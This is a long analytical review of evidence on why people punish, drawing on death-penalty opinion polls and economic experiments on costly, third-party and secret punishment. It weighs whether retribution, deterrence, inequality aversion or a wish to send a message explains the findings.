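The psychologist Neil Vidmar studied both retributive and utilitarian motives in *Retributive and Utilitarian Motives and Other Correlates of Canadian Attitudes* (1974), two years before Canada abolished the death penalty for murder. Ellsworth and Ross (1983), in *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, surveyed 500 residents of Northern California, of whom 58.8% favoured the death penalty, 30.8% opposed it and the rest were undecided. Respondents knew little about the facts of capital punishment, and said their attitude would not change if their beliefs about deterrence were wrong.

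Opponents who would still oppose executions even if they learned that executions deter murder presumably think that the state should not kill, whatever the benefits. So neither side's attitude seems to have depended on beliefs about deterrence, although only the supporters' answers are evidence about why people want to punish.

Gallup put similar questions to national samples. In 1991 it asked supporters of the death penalty whether they would favour or oppose it if new evidence showed that it "does not lower the murder rate". *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (Radelet and Akers, 1996) reports the results, along with those of a similar question from 1986 and another from 1991 about life imprisonment without parole. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures.

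| Poll | What respondents supposed | Support at first | Support on that supposition | Share of supporters lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Executions do not deter murder | 70% | 51% | 27% |
| 1991 | Executions do not deter murder | 76% | 52% | 32% |
| 1991 | Life without parole is available | 76% | 53% | 30% |

Radelet and Akers conclude that belief in deterrence is a major reason for supporting the death penalty. Phoebe Ellsworth and Samuel Gross, who reviewed the research on death penalty attitudes in 1994, drew the opposite conclusion from such answers, because most supporters did not change their position. The figures fit both interpretations, since around three in ten supporters said their support depended on deterrence and the other seven said they would want executions without it.

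Even the figure of three in ten understates how much deterrence mattered to the people who believed in it. In 1991, 41% of the public already thought that the death penalty did not lower the murder rate, so being asked to suppose this gave them no reason to change their minds. Supporters who believed in deterrence or were unsure therefore made up at most 59% of the public. If the 24% who switched all came from this group, at least two-fifths of the group switched. The true share is probably higher, since some of the 59% must have opposed the death penalty to begin with.

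### Whether executions deter murder

A respondent may refuse to suppose that executions don't deter, which is somewhat understandable because studies have disagreed. In 1975 the economist Isaac Ehrlich estimated that each execution in the United States between 1933 and 1969 had prevented eight murders. His student Stephen Layson later estimated about 18. Other scholars strongly criticised both estimates, and most studies of the time found that the death penalty had about the same effect on homicide as long imprisonment.

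In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the previous three decades of research and concluded that it did not show whether capital punishment raises the murder rate, lowers it or has no effect. The committee found that the studies had mostly ignored the prison terms murderers would otherwise serve, even though the deterrent effect of execution can only be measured relative to another punishment. It also found that the studies relied on implausible assumptions about how potential murderers judge the risk of execution.

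In a later study, the criminologist Stephen Oliphant (2022) compared each of four states that had suspended executions with a weighted combination of other states, chosen to match its earlier homicide rate. He found no evidence that stopping executions had led to more homicides.

Criminologists have long been more sceptical than the committee. Radelet and Akers asked 67 current and former presidents of three American scholarly associations whether the death penalty lowers the murder rate, and told them to answer from the research rather than from their own opinions of the punishment. They found that 83.6% thought it did not, about twice the share of the general public. But few of the presidents had studied capital punishment, and a lack of good evidence for an effect does not prove that there is none.

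People who doubt that executions deter murder may still support them as a deterrent. Suppose a woman thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that Ehrlich was right, and otherwise no effect. She expects an execution to prevent 0.8 murders on average, which may be enough to make her favour it even if she places no value on desert. Yet she could sincerely tell a pollster that executions probably don't deter. Gallup's supposition is meant to reduce the expected number to zero, but a respondent who doubts that any evidence could settle the matter may still expect executions to prevent some murders.

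### Supporters who already doubt deterrence

People who don't believe that the death penalty deters crime can be asked whether they support it without having to imagine that it has no deterrent effect. Oliphant and Cerda (2026), in *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 3,554 adults, in which 66% favoured the death penalty and 68% thought it morally justified for a crime like murder, but only 39% thought that it deterred serious crime. Among supporters, 90% called it morally justified and 50% called it a deterrent. About a third of all American adults therefore favour the death penalty without saying that it deters.

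This is better evidence than an answer about an imaginary discovery, because these respondents are describing what they think now. But the survey offered two statements, that the death penalty does or does not deter people, and someone who thinks it deters a few might have picked the second. Calling a punishment morally justified also doesn't show that a person wants it for its own sake. Someone who thinks punishment should prevent crime could call the death penalty morally justified, and 26% of its opponents did too. Some of those opponents may think that murderers deserve to die but fear killing an innocent person.

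Changes over time also suggest that support for the death penalty does not depend mainly on belief in deterrence. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, 62% of Americans told Gallup in 1985 that the death penalty deterred murder, but only 34% did in 2006. Support fell much less. By Gallup's figures, it was 72% in 1985, rose to 80% in 1994, and averaged 66% between 2000 and 2010. Something else could have kept support high in the meantime, but the sharp drop in the murder rate during the 1990s is an unlikely explanation, since it should have made executions seem less necessary.

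Supporters' stated reasons changed less than their belief in deterrence. When Gallup asked them in 1991 why they favoured the death penalty, half gave some version of "an eye for an eye" and 13% mentioned deterrence. In 2014 the figures were 35% and 6%, and another 14% said that murderers deserve it. Many more supporters cite deterrence when they can give several reasons. BIV (2020), a Vancouver business publication, described a poll in which 68% of American supporters agreed with the principle of an eye for an eye and 47% with deterrence. Evidently, many people who would not think of deterrence unprompted accept it as a reason when it is offered.

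Support has since fallen by Gallup's measure. Jones (2026) reports in *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level* that 49% of adults favour the death penalty for convicted murderers, the first reading below half since 1971. Miller (2026) reports in *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution* that Gallup questioned 1,200 adults after a failed execution in Tennessee, and that 45% opposed the death penalty.

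Pew's 66%, from July of the same year, is much higher than Gallup's figure largely because Pew surveys people mostly online and Gallup by telephone. Pew ran both kinds of survey side by side in August 2020 and found 65% in favour online but 52% by telephone. Opposition was also ten points higher by telephone, so undecided people can't account for the gap. Perhaps some people who favour executions would rather not say so to an interviewer. If so, telephone polls may also undercount people who would support executions even if they deterred nobody.

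### Other reasons to keep supporting it

A supporter who no longer believes in deterrence may still favour the death penalty for incapacitation, because an executed murderer cannot kill again. The last row of the Gallup table suggests that this matters to many people, since offering life without parole reduced support by almost the same amount as denying deterrence did. Radelet and Akers note that respondents often wrongly believe that a murderer who is not executed will be free after a short sentence. Someone who would favour executions even if they deterred nobody may therefore want to protect the public from released murderers.

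We can't combine the two answers to find out how many people favour executions for reasons other than deterrence and incapacitation. A supporter might want both to deter murderers and to keep them locked up, and either aim might be enough for her to favour the death penalty. She would still favour it when Gallup asks her to assume that it doesn't deter, because it incapacitates, and when Gallup offers life without parole as an alternative, because she thinks executions deter. Her answers would match a retributivist's, and only a question that removed both reasons at once could tell the two apart.

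The poll in BIV suggests two more reasons, neither of which depends on deterrence. Among American supporters, 42% said that executions bring closure to victims' families, and 43% said that they save taxpayers' money. A wish to comfort the family is especially hard to separate from retribution, because the execution may comfort them only if they want the murderer to suffer. The supporter would then want the execution as a means of comforting a family that wants it for its own sake.

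Vidmar and Miller identify further aims that look retributive but concern the effects of punishment on other people. Someone may want a murderer punished so that law-abiding citizens don't become discouraged, or so that the victim's relatives don't take revenge themselves. Vidmar and Miller also use "retribution" for a wish to reassert a threatened rule and to see one's community agree that the rule is right. A person with that wish might favour executions even if they deterred nobody, but only if people heard about them. By the definition used here, she wants to send a message, and the polls can't distinguish her from someone who wants the murderer to get what he deserves.

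Fear of crime explains support for the death penalty less well than one might expect. In a 1976 review, the Government of Canada pointed out that women feared violent crime much more than men did but supported the death penalty less, and inferred that fear has little influence on support. The comparison doesn't prove this, because women may, for reasons unrelated to fear, be less willing to see anyone killed. But it is evidence against the idea that supporters are mostly frightened people looking for protection.

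Ellsworth and Ross suggest, more radically, that a person's attitude to the death penalty may be an undifferentiated, emotional expression of their ideological self-image. Their respondents tended to endorse every reason that agreed with their attitude. Among supporters, 82% agreed that the country needed capital punishment to show criminals that "we really mean business about wiping out crime", compared with 3.1% of opponents. People who had formed their attitude by weighing the reasons would presumably have found some arguments on their own side unconvincing.

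They also asked whether the death penalty should be mandatory, discretionary or unavailable for various crimes. Respondents used these options to show how strongly they felt, and many who chose "mandatory" did not actually want everyone convicted of the crime to be executed. Such people may do the same when asked whether they would still favour executions that deterred nobody. Their "yes" may mean only that they are strongly in favour, not that they have tried to imagine a world where executions are useless.

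This explanation competes with deterrence more clearly than with retribution. Supporters of the death penalty may see themselves as people who believe that murderers should die for what they did, and may really want them to die. But telling a pollster so has no consequences for them, and they may care about expressing the belief rather than about whether murderers are executed.

### When the attitude comes before the belief

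Supporters of the death penalty are much more likely than opponents to believe that it deters crime. Either this belief leads people to support executions, or people who already support executions come to believe in deterrence. In the second case, they would still support executions if they stopped believing in it.

The best-known evidence that people judge research on deterrence by their existing position comes from Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979). They recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and believed it deterred murder, and 24 who opposed it and doubted that it did. Every student read about two invented studies. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted capital punishment. The other compared neighbouring states with and without it. One study found a deterrent effect and the other found the opposite. The experimenters swapped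 the results for half the students so that neither method always favoured the same side.

Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each thought that the study agreeing with their own view was better conducted and more convincing, whichever method it had used. After reading the same mixed evidence, both groups reported that their original views had become stronger.

Lord and his colleagues thought it could be rational to be more suspicious of a surprising result. A physicist who reads that something has travelled faster than light is right to look for a faulty instrument. They thought the students went wrong by using their beliefs to judge which study to trust and then counting that study as new support for those beliefs.

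The experiment also has a weakness as evidence about motive, because the students in each group shared both an attitude to executions and a belief about deterrence, and the design can't show which biased them. Someone who didn't want murderers to suffer but had long believed that executions saved lives might also have distrusted a study that found the opposite.

The increase in disagreement has also been hard to replicate. Arthur Miller and colleagues (1993) again found that people rated studies that supported their views more highly and said that their views had hardened. But they found little hardening when they compared attitudes measured before and after reading. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) studied capital punishment again with a larger sample. They randomly varied which evidence people read, whereas everyone in the original experiment had read one study on each side. They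 found no backlash, and supporters and opponents both tended to move slightly in the direction of the evidence.

Evidence against deterrence can reduce support for executions. In 1972, US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that most Americans would oppose the death penalty if they were properly informed about it. Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar tested this in 1976 by giving adults arguments and research findings about how useful capital punishment is, how humane it is, or both. Vidmar and Miller report that only the information about usefulness reduced support.

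That result is hard to reconcile with what Ellsworth and Ross's respondents said, which was that being wrong about deterrence would not change their views. It fits better with Gallup's polls, in which about three in ten supporters expected to change their minds. Some of the people who change their minds may also have wanted retribution, but not enough to favour execution over prison for that reason alone.

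## Costly punishment by third parties in anonymous one-shot games

Supporting the death penalty in a poll costs nothing, but economists have also tested whether people will pay to punish a stranger who has not harmed them and whom they will never meet again.

### The third-party punishment game

The economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher published the standard experiment in 2004. Sixty-six students in Zurich played in groups of three. Player A, called the dictator, started with 100 points and could give Player B anything from 0 to 50. B started with nothing and had no say. Player C, the third party, had 50 points and could spend them on "deduction points". Each deduction point cost C one point and took three from the dictator. The experimenters never mentioned punishment in the instructions. Nobody learned the other players' identities, each group played only once, and the experimenters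 paid everyone in Swiss francs according to their points.

If the dictator keeps everything and C does nothing, he leaves with 100 points and she with 50. If she spends 10 points to punish him, he leaves with 70 and she with 40, while B still has nothing. C ends up with 50 points minus whatever she spends, and she has no later rounds to earn it back. A selfish third party will therefore never pay to punish, and a selfish dictator who expects this will give nothing.

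About 60% of the third parties paid to punish at each level of giving below an equal split. Third parties, including those who spent nothing, spent an average of 14 points to punish a dictator who gave nothing, which cost him 42, and they spent less on more generous dictators. A dictator who kept everything could therefore expect to leave with 58 points, slightly more than the 50 he would have had after sharing equally. But those who did punish him must have spent about 23 points on average, enough to leave him with about 30. Most punishers evidently spent more than a token amount, but punishments of this size could reflect either what they thought he deserved or what they thought would deter him.

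In another experiment, A and B each had 10 points and could keep them or give them to the other player, in which case the experimenters tripled them. If both gave their points away, each would earn 30, but each could earn more by keeping his own. Of 24 third parties, 11 punished a player who had kept his points while his partner gave hers away. Only five punished when both had kept their points, and third parties spent almost six times as much on average in the first case as in the second. The act was the same, but most people would consider it worse to exploit a generous partner than to withhold money from a selfish one. This fits well with the idea that people punish because they think the offender deserves it, though the exploiter also ended up richer than everyone else.

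### Victims and bystanders

In the best-known experiment on costly punishment, the punishers were group members rather than third parties. In 2002 Fehr and Simon Gächter had students play the public goods game in groups that changed every round, so nobody met the same person twice. A player who punished a free-rider, someone who contributed little, could not benefit from the free-rider's later contributions, because they would go to other groups. Even so, 84% of the players punished at least once. Cooperation flourished when players could punish but broke down otherwise.

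Fehr and Gächter called this altruistic punishment, because the punisher pays and strangers benefit. The name describes the effect of punishing, but the motive may have been different. A free-rider had cost everyone in his group money, so the punishers could have been taking revenge. He also had more rounds to play, so they could have been trying to protect his next group. They might even have hoped to benefit themselves, since, as the economists Fudenberg and Pathak point out in *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, a player might think that punishing now will set off more punishment and eventually make her own future partners more generous. In their experiment, players still punished when nobody would learn of it until the game was over.

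Fehr and Fischbacher compared victims with third parties directly. Recipients could punish either their own dictator or one in another group for giving too little. For every 10 points by which a gift fell short of an equal split, victims spent about 4.5 points and third parties about 2.1. In the game with tripled points, 67% of victims punished a partner who had kept his points, and they spent 8.4 points on average. 59% of third parties punished a player who had exploited a generous stranger, but they spent only 3.1 points.

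What a dictator deserves does not depend on who punishes him. If people punished only to give him what he deserved, and cared about this equally whether or not they were the victim, victims and bystanders should have spent about the same. More than half of what victims spent on punishing stingy dictators therefore seems to need another explanation. The obvious one is anger at their own loss, but victims also had more inequality to correct. Each extra point a dictator keeps widens the gap between him and his recipient by two points, because he has one more and she has one less, but widens the gap between him and a bystander by only one.

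### Third parties in 15 populations

Fehr and Fischbacher's players were all students in one city. Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, tested 1,762 adults from 15 populations on five continents, including foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya and city workers in Ghana. The dictator divided a full day's local wage. The third party had half that amount and could pay a fifth of it to punish the dictator.

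Suppose the dictator had $100 and gave the recipient $10. The third party could then keep their own $50 or spend $10 of it to cut the dictator's earnings from $90 to $60. The recipient left with $10 either way.

Two-thirds of the third parties were willing to pay a tenth of a day's wage to punish a dictator who gave nothing. The figure was about 28% among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania, and over 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. In every population, people were more likely to punish a dictator who gave less than half than one who split the money equally.

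Willingness to punish is therefore not limited to Western students, but its strength varies greatly between populations. Population accounted for 38% of the variation in the smallest gift that third parties would leave unpunished. Sex, age, education, household size, income and wealth together accounted for only 11% when the researchers left population out of the analysis. Populations that punished more also tended to give more in a dictator game without punishment, as Henrich and colleagues expected if punishment and generosity evolve together in a culture.

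These differences suggest that people learn much of their readiness to punish from those around them. But the differences don't show whether people want punishment for its own sake. A Maragoli child might learn to want stingy people to suffer, or might learn only a rule that one should punish them.

### Whether the game creates the punishment it measures

The standard game may greatly exaggerate how willing people are to punish. Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013), in *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, point out that the third party has nothing to do except take money from the dictator, so she will look like a punisher even if she makes a mistake or just wants to take part. The other players usually see the result, so she may also be thinking of her reputation.

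Experimenters usually ask third parties to decide in advance how they would respond to each possible gift. This provides data on responses even to gifts that dictators rarely make. But a third party who considers gifts of 0, 10 and 20 in turn may infer that the experimenters expect a different answer for each. She also has to predict how she would feel about a stingy dictator, and people often predict their feelings badly.

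Pedersen and colleagues tried to remove all these problems at once. They told 315 students at the University of Miami that they would play with two other people, but a computer program played both roles. Everyone received $5, and the dictator took either nothing or $4 from the recipient. The participant was either the recipient or a witness. In the next round, the participant received another $5 and was paired with the same dictator, with no third player watching. She could give him money, do nothing, or pay 25 cents for each dollar she wanted him to lose.

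| Role of the participant when the dictator took $4 | Number of people | Paid to punish him | Took at least $4 from him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 61 | 21 | 13 |
| Witness | 65 | 11 | 2 |

The witnesses' choices, counting gifts as well as punishments, did not differ reliably from doing nothing. Pedersen and colleagues concentrate on punishments of at least $4, because a dictator who loses less than he took still makes a profit and has no reason to stop. That threshold is sensible for deterrence, but a witness who thinks the dictator deserves to lose something might take only a dollar or two from him, and 17% of the witnesses did pay to punish. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that most bystanders want to punish, but no good reason to doubt that some do.

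The researchers also asked about emotions. Victims were angrier than people whom the dictator had left alone, but witnesses of the theft were hardly angrier than witnesses of fair treatment, once the researchers controlled for envy. On a scale from 0 to 5, the witnesses' average anger was 0.5 after the theft and 0.4 after fair treatment. The witnesses judged the theft's fairness and wrongness much as the victims did, so they did not seem to excuse it. But they envied the dictator, who now had $9 while they had $5. If people report envy as anger in a questionnaire, it could be mistaken for moral outrage.

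This is weaker evidence that envy caused the punishment. When 45 other witnesses also started with $9, they were less envious but did not punish significantly less. With so little punishment in either group, a real difference would have been hard to detect. Anger and envy were also strongly correlated (0.64), so controlling for envy may have hidden some of the anger of people who felt both.

To test whether people mispredict their reactions, the researchers asked other people to imagine the same game. Of the online participants who imagined witnessing the theft, 16% said they would take at least $4 from the dictator, whereas 3% of the real witnesses had done so. But the online participants were older and not necessarily students. Among Miami students who imagined it, only 6% said they would, which is too close to 3% to show much with samples of this size. Their predictions of anger were more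 clearly wrong, as they expected to feel 1.4 points of it, nearly three times what the real witnesses reported.

Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that they changed too many things to know which feature of the standard game inflates punishment. In 2018 Pedersen and McCullough, with William McAuliffe, reported five further experiments that used insults instead of money. Participants punished a stranger who had insulted them and, to a lesser extent, one who had insulted their friend. They punished someone for insulting another stranger in only one of the five experiments, where they may have feared that other bystanders would disapprove if they did nothing.

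The standard game also assigns people the role of punisher whether or not they want it. In a 2025 study, Mitsuishi and Kawamura let people avoid that role. In ordinary life, someone who dislikes confrontation can often look away before she has to decide. A person who would fine a stingy dictator if she had to judge him, but would rather not judge him at all, may be acting from a sense of obligation more than from a desire to see stingy people suffer.

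Third parties in the laboratory spend more to punish worse offences, but the field experiment in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* found no such increase. This result doesn't favour retribution or deterrence, since either motive would lead people to punish worse offences more harshly. It may only reflect the risk of punishing, because a bystander in the street may reasonably expect a more flagrant offender to be more dangerous. In Zurich, a deduction point cost the same whatever the dictator had done, and he could not retaliate.

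### Punishing to make people more equal

A third party may want to take money from the dictator because she dislikes inequality, whether or not he deserves to lose it. In the standard game, each point she spends takes three from the dictator, which narrows the gap between them by two points and the gap between her and the recipient by one. Someone who wants everyone to have about the same amount will therefore pay to punish a stingy dictator and leave a generous one alone, as a retributivist would.

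Economists distinguish people who dislike any inequality from people who only dislike having less than others. The second group may just be envious. Neither group needs to value retribution for its own sake, since an accidental loss to the better-off person would satisfy them just as well.

One of Fehr and Fischbacher's results fits this explanation badly. In the game with tripled points, when both players kept their points, each had 25 before any punishment and the third party had 40. Punishing either player made the third party even richer by comparison, yet five of the 24 third parties did it. However, two of the 24 punished a player who had given his points to a partner who kept hers, which is hard to explain by desert or by a dislike of selfishness. A few of the choices may therefore have been mistakes, and five people are too few to rule out much.

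Other experiments have tested more directly whether victims punish out of revenge or to reduce inequality, with conflicting results. Raihani and McAuliffe concluded in 2012 that people punish because they dislike inequality rather than for revenge. In 2015, Bone and Raihani found evidence of both motives. In 2021, Deutchman and colleagues, including Raihani and McAuliffe, concluded that revenge was a strong motive and dislike of inequality a weak one. There is also evidence that people will pay to reduce income differences that no player caused, which neither revenge nor the idea that people deserve punishment can explain.

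### Six games to separate the motives

In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) had the same people play several games, because a person's choices across games reveal more about their motives than any single choice. They recruited representative samples of adults online, 1,014 in the United Kingdom and 996 in the United States. In each game, another player either stole 20 pence or did nothing. The participant decided in advance, for both cases, whether to pay 10 pence to reduce that player's money, usually by 30 pence.

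| Game | Participant and other player at the start | After a theft | Special feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70p and 10p | 50p and 30p | The thief is still poorer than the participant |
| B | 70p and 30p | 50p and 50p | The theft makes them equal |
| C | 70p and 30p | 50p and 50p | A computer decides whether the other player steals |
| D | 70p and 30p | 50p and 50p | Paying 10p removes only 10p |
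| E | 70p and 50p | 50p and 70p | The thief becomes richer than the participant |
| F | £1.00 and 70p | £1.00 and 90p | The thief robs a third player, who falls from 70p to 50p |

Each participant made 12 decisions. The researchers worked out which decisions each of nine strategies would produce, then counted the participants whose decisions exactly matched one of the strategies. For example, someone who wants to deter people from robbing her would punish deliberate thieves in the four games where she is the victim, but would not punish in Game C, where the other player did not choose to steal. Someone who only wants to avoid having less than others would punish only the thief in Game E.

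| Strategy, as the researchers label it | Whom the participant punishes | Exact matches | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never punish | Nobody | 873 | 43.4% |
| Egalitarian | Thieves in E and F | 136 | 6.8% |
| Avoid having less | The thief in E | 129 | 6.4% |
| Norm-enforcing | Thieves in A, B, D, E and F | 24 | 1.2% |
| Deterrent | Thieves in A, B, D and E | 15 | 0.7% |
| Revenge | Thieves in A to E, including the computer's choice | 11 | 0.5% |
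| Competitive | Everyone except in D | 4 | 0.2% |
| Seek to have more | Thieves in B and C | 2 | 0.1% |
| Antisocial | Only players who did not steal | 0 | 0% |
| No match | Any other combination | 816 | 40.6% |

The two strategies that reduce inequality together account for 13% of participants, far more than the strategies based on deterrence, norms or revenge. Claessens and colleagues conclude that when people did punish, their behaviour fitted a concern for equality better than a wish to change how others behave.

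An exact match is a strict standard, because someone who followed one of these strategies but made mistakes in 5% of decisions would get all 12 right only about 54% of the time. The researchers therefore also used a statistical model that allowed for mistakes and assigned everyone to one of the nine strategies or to random choice. Never punishing remained the most likely strategy, followed by the egalitarian one. But the model could include only strategies the researchers had thought of. Many people punished only the thief in Game F, and support for the egalitarian strategy weakened when the researchers added this pattern to the model.

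For the question of retribution, the labels are a bigger problem than the mistakes. No strategy is labelled retributive, but a person who wants thieves to get what they deserve would punish every deliberate thief and spare a player whose choice was made by a computer. The researchers call exactly those choices norm-enforcing, though they acknowledge that they could not measure later compliance with a norm because nobody interacted twice. Similarly, a victim who wants revenge only for deliberate harm would match the deterrent strategy, not the one labelled revenge.

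The egalitarian rows may also include some retributivists. The thief in Game A has only 10 pence and steals from someone with 70. Many people would think he deserves less punishment than the thief in Game F, who robs someone no richer than himself. A retributivist who will pay to punish just the worst thefts could therefore punish only in Games E and F. Telling her apart from an egalitarian would have required a game in which a computer made the other player richer than the participant. An egalitarian would pay to reduce that player's money, but a retributivist would see no reason to. Game C can't distinguish them because the computer's theft only makes the two players equal.

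Game F is the only game with a third-party victim, so people who punished only in this game may have been acting on the victim's behalf. But it also has the largest inequality, because the thief ends up 40 pence ahead of the person he robbed, and they may have wanted to reduce that gap. Participants also had more money in this game than in any other, so they may have found it easier to part with 10 pence.

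The people who never punished are also hard to interpret. Claessens and colleagues report that 72% of them agreed that they had not wanted to pay to reduce anyone's bonus but would have done it for free, though agreement was low in the sample as a whole. Those who meant it may have wanted thieves punished but been unwilling to pay 10 pence for it.

Only 62% of participants believed that their decisions had real consequences for anyone else. The researchers reply that people generally behave similarly in real and hypothetical versions of such games. That would make the overall figures more trustworthy, but a participant who thinks the thief doesn't exist cannot be paying to make him suffer. She may be expressing disapproval of thieves, or doing what she thinks the experiment is meant to have her do.

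After the games, participants rated how well various reasons described their choices. These ratings predicted the strategies of people who enforced norms, sought equality, tried to have more than others, never punished or chose at random. For example, people who said they wanted everyone to end up with the same bonus were more likely to be egalitarians. Claessens and colleagues conclude that people have some insight into why they punish. However, the ratings did not clearly predict the deterrent strategy, whereas Crockett and colleagues' players had reported deterrent motives accurately. The new result may mean little, because only 15 people matched the deterrent strategy exactly.

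The participants gave their reasons after making all 12 decisions, so some may have inferred their motives from what they had just done, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect. Some of the statements also describe whom a person punished more than what she hoped to achieve. Someone may be right to agree that she "wanted to punish people who harmed others", but her answer doesn't show whether she wanted those people to suffer or to stop harming others.

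## Secret punishment and what satisfies the punisher

A fine in an economic game takes money from the offender, but he usually also learns from it that somebody thinks he behaved badly. Even in a one-shot anonymous game, people may therefore punish him in the hope that he will treat others better after he leaves the laboratory. Nadelhoffer, Heshmati and colleagues (2013) argue in *Folk Retributivism and the Communication Confound* that this hope could explain all the earlier evidence that people punish for retribution. To rule out this explanation, researchers have to let people punish offenders who will never find out they were punished. The secret fine in Baron's vaccine cases did not rule it out, because the company would know it had paid.

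### Fines that the offender never discovers

Crockett and colleagues used a game with three players. A punisher and a bystander each had 5 Swiss francs, which they could entrust to a trustee. The experimenters multiplied each sum by a whole number between 2 and 6 before passing it on, and the trustee could return half of it, a quarter or nothing. In some games the trustee decided what to return to the punisher, while a computer decided what the bystander got back. If the trustee returned nothing, the punisher was the victim. In other games the trustee decided for the bystander and the computer decided for the punisher, who only observed the trustee's choice. Finally, the punisher received another 5 francs, and every 10 centimes he spent on punishment took 20 from the trustee.

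In open games, the trustee's payment came by post with a letter telling him whether the punisher had fined him and by how much. In hidden games he got no such letter, and he could not work out the fine from his payment because he did not know the multiplier or how much the computer had returned. Suppose he returned nothing to the punisher. If the multiplier was 4, he received 40 francs. If the computer then returned 10 to the bystander, he had 30 left, and the largest possible fine would leave him with 20. But he would also end up with 20 francs if the multiplier was 2, the computer returned nothing and the punisher did not fine him.

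The punishers were 111 men with an average age of 23. Before playing, they had to pass a quiz to show they understood that trustees in hidden games would never learn of a fine. Each man then played 54 games with different strangers, whose choices the experimenters had already collected, and one game drawn at random determined his pay.

Both victims and observers fined unfair trustees more often than fair ones, even in secret. The table shows how strongly the amount they spent depended on what the trustee had returned, as a standardised effect size. Psychologists usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

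| Punisher | Hidden fines | Open fines |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Observer | 0.47 | 0.70 |

These figures measure how consistently people spent more to punish unfair trustees, not how many francs they spent. The result for observers' hidden fines is the least certain because it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

Dislike of inequality cannot fully explain the hidden fines. In some games the computer made all the trustee's decisions, so a trustee could end up just as rich without having chosen to keep anything. Punishers spent more on secretly fining trustees who had chosen to return nothing than on fining trustees for whom the computer had returned nothing. Claessens and colleagues' six games did not include this comparison.

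Victims also spent more than observers on hidden fines for deliberate selfishness, but not significantly more when the computer had made the choice. So victims probably spend more because they are angry at the person who wronged them, rather than because they have more inequality to correct.

A fine that the trustee never discovers cannot deter him from being selfish again, so anyone who still pays to impose one must want something other than deterrence. Both victims and observers punished more when the trustee would learn of the fine, and Crockett and colleagues treat the extra punishment as a measure of the wish to deter or to communicate a norm. They acknowledge that it may also reflect a wish to hurt the trustee's feelings. If so, hidden fines would understate the desire for retribution.

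A rule of thumb about deterrence explains these results less well than it explains the sentencing experiments. The punishers had passed a quiz about hidden fines and on average spent less on them than on open ones, so at least some must have taken the secrecy into account. But the averages do not show whether the men who reduced their hidden fines still paid something. Some may have stopped fining in secret, while others followed the same rule whether or not the trustee would find out. The experiment did not include a correction test, which could have distinguished these groups. Afterwards, the men rated deterrence well above retribution as a motive, at 3.1 against 1.8 out of 5, although wanting to deter gave them no reason to fine anyone in secret.

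Nadelhoffer and colleagues found that people were no less likely to punish when the offender would never know. In their experiment with real money, one player could destroy up to half of another's 20 tokens without gaining anything. A third player could then take some or all of the destroyer's 10 tokens, at no cost to herself. Some third players read that the destroyer would notice the loss, while others read that he did not know he was due any tokens and so would not notice.

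The researchers divided 180 people among five conditions, only two of which tested third players, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. But their game has an advantage over most others, because a wish for equality can't explain why a player would fine an offender who destroyed 10 tokens. All three players were then left with 10, and fining him made them less equal.

### Giving up a larger fine in order to explain it

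Punishers may prefer open fines because they want the offender either to feel bad or to understand what he did wrong. Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It’s Not about the Money. It’s about Sending a Message!*, separated these motives in a preregistered experiment, meaning they had published their plan for collecting and excluding data in advance. They recruited 1,959 Americans online and put most of them into pairs. One member of each pair divided 50 tedious tasks between the two, although each would earn $1.50. The experimenters let this person choose only between giving the partner 40 tasks and giving the partner 45. The partner saw the unfair division but did not know that the choice had been restricted.

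The partner then learned that both players would receive a surprise $1 bonus, and that she could cut the other's bonus by 50 or 90 cents without paying anything. Only the 50-cent cut could come with a message, and the message differed between groups. These figures show the choices of the 805 partners whose answers the researchers analysed, and are partly calculated from the paper's regression results.

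| What the offender would read after a 50-cent cut | No cut | 50-cent cut | 90-cent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 20% | 43% |
| That his bonus was 50 cents lower | 31% | 26% | 42% |
| That it was lower because he had been unfair | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| That his partner had lowered it because he had been unfair | 32% | 34% | 34% |

When people could explain the punishment, more of them chose the smaller cut and fewer chose the larger one, while the share who punished nobody hardly changed. Evidently, some people who would have taken 90 cents were content to take 50 if the offender would learn why. When the offender would learn only that he had lost money, slightly more people chose the smaller cut, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

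Molnar and colleagues conclude that there is very little evidence of people wanting merely to inflict suffering. They asked the partners how each option would make the offender feel, on a scale from −100 to 100. The partners expected a secret 90-cent cut to leave him feeling roughly neutral, since he would receive an unexpected 10 cents. They expected a 50-cent cut that he knew about to make him feel bad, about −44 on average, whether or not he learned the reason. So if the partners had mainly wanted him to feel bad, they should have chosen the smaller cut about as often when the message gave no reason as when it gave one.

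That is good evidence that people cared more about the offender's understanding than about his distress, at least after a minor wrong. It conflicts with Crockett and colleagues' findings less than it seems, because the two groups define retribution differently. Crockett and colleagues mean wanting a wrongdoer to be worse off, while Molnar and colleagues mean wanting him to feel it.

In the group with no messages, 63% of participants took money from an offender who would never know he had lost any. Molnar and colleagues attribute this to a concern for fair shares, which is plausible because the offender got the same pay for a quarter of the work or less. But a participant who thought the offender deserved to lose his bonus would have made the same cut. To tell these motives apart, the researchers would have needed a group in which a computer divided the work.

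Partners may also have explained the cut to make the offender treat other people better. Those who expected this effect were more likely to choose the 50-cent cut. Giving a reason made that cut about 15 percentage points more popular, or about 12 points after the researchers controlled for the expected effect on his behaviour. By this estimate, deterrence explains only about a sixth of the preference. It may explain somewhat more, since a single rating given after the decision is a rough measure of what someone hoped to achieve.

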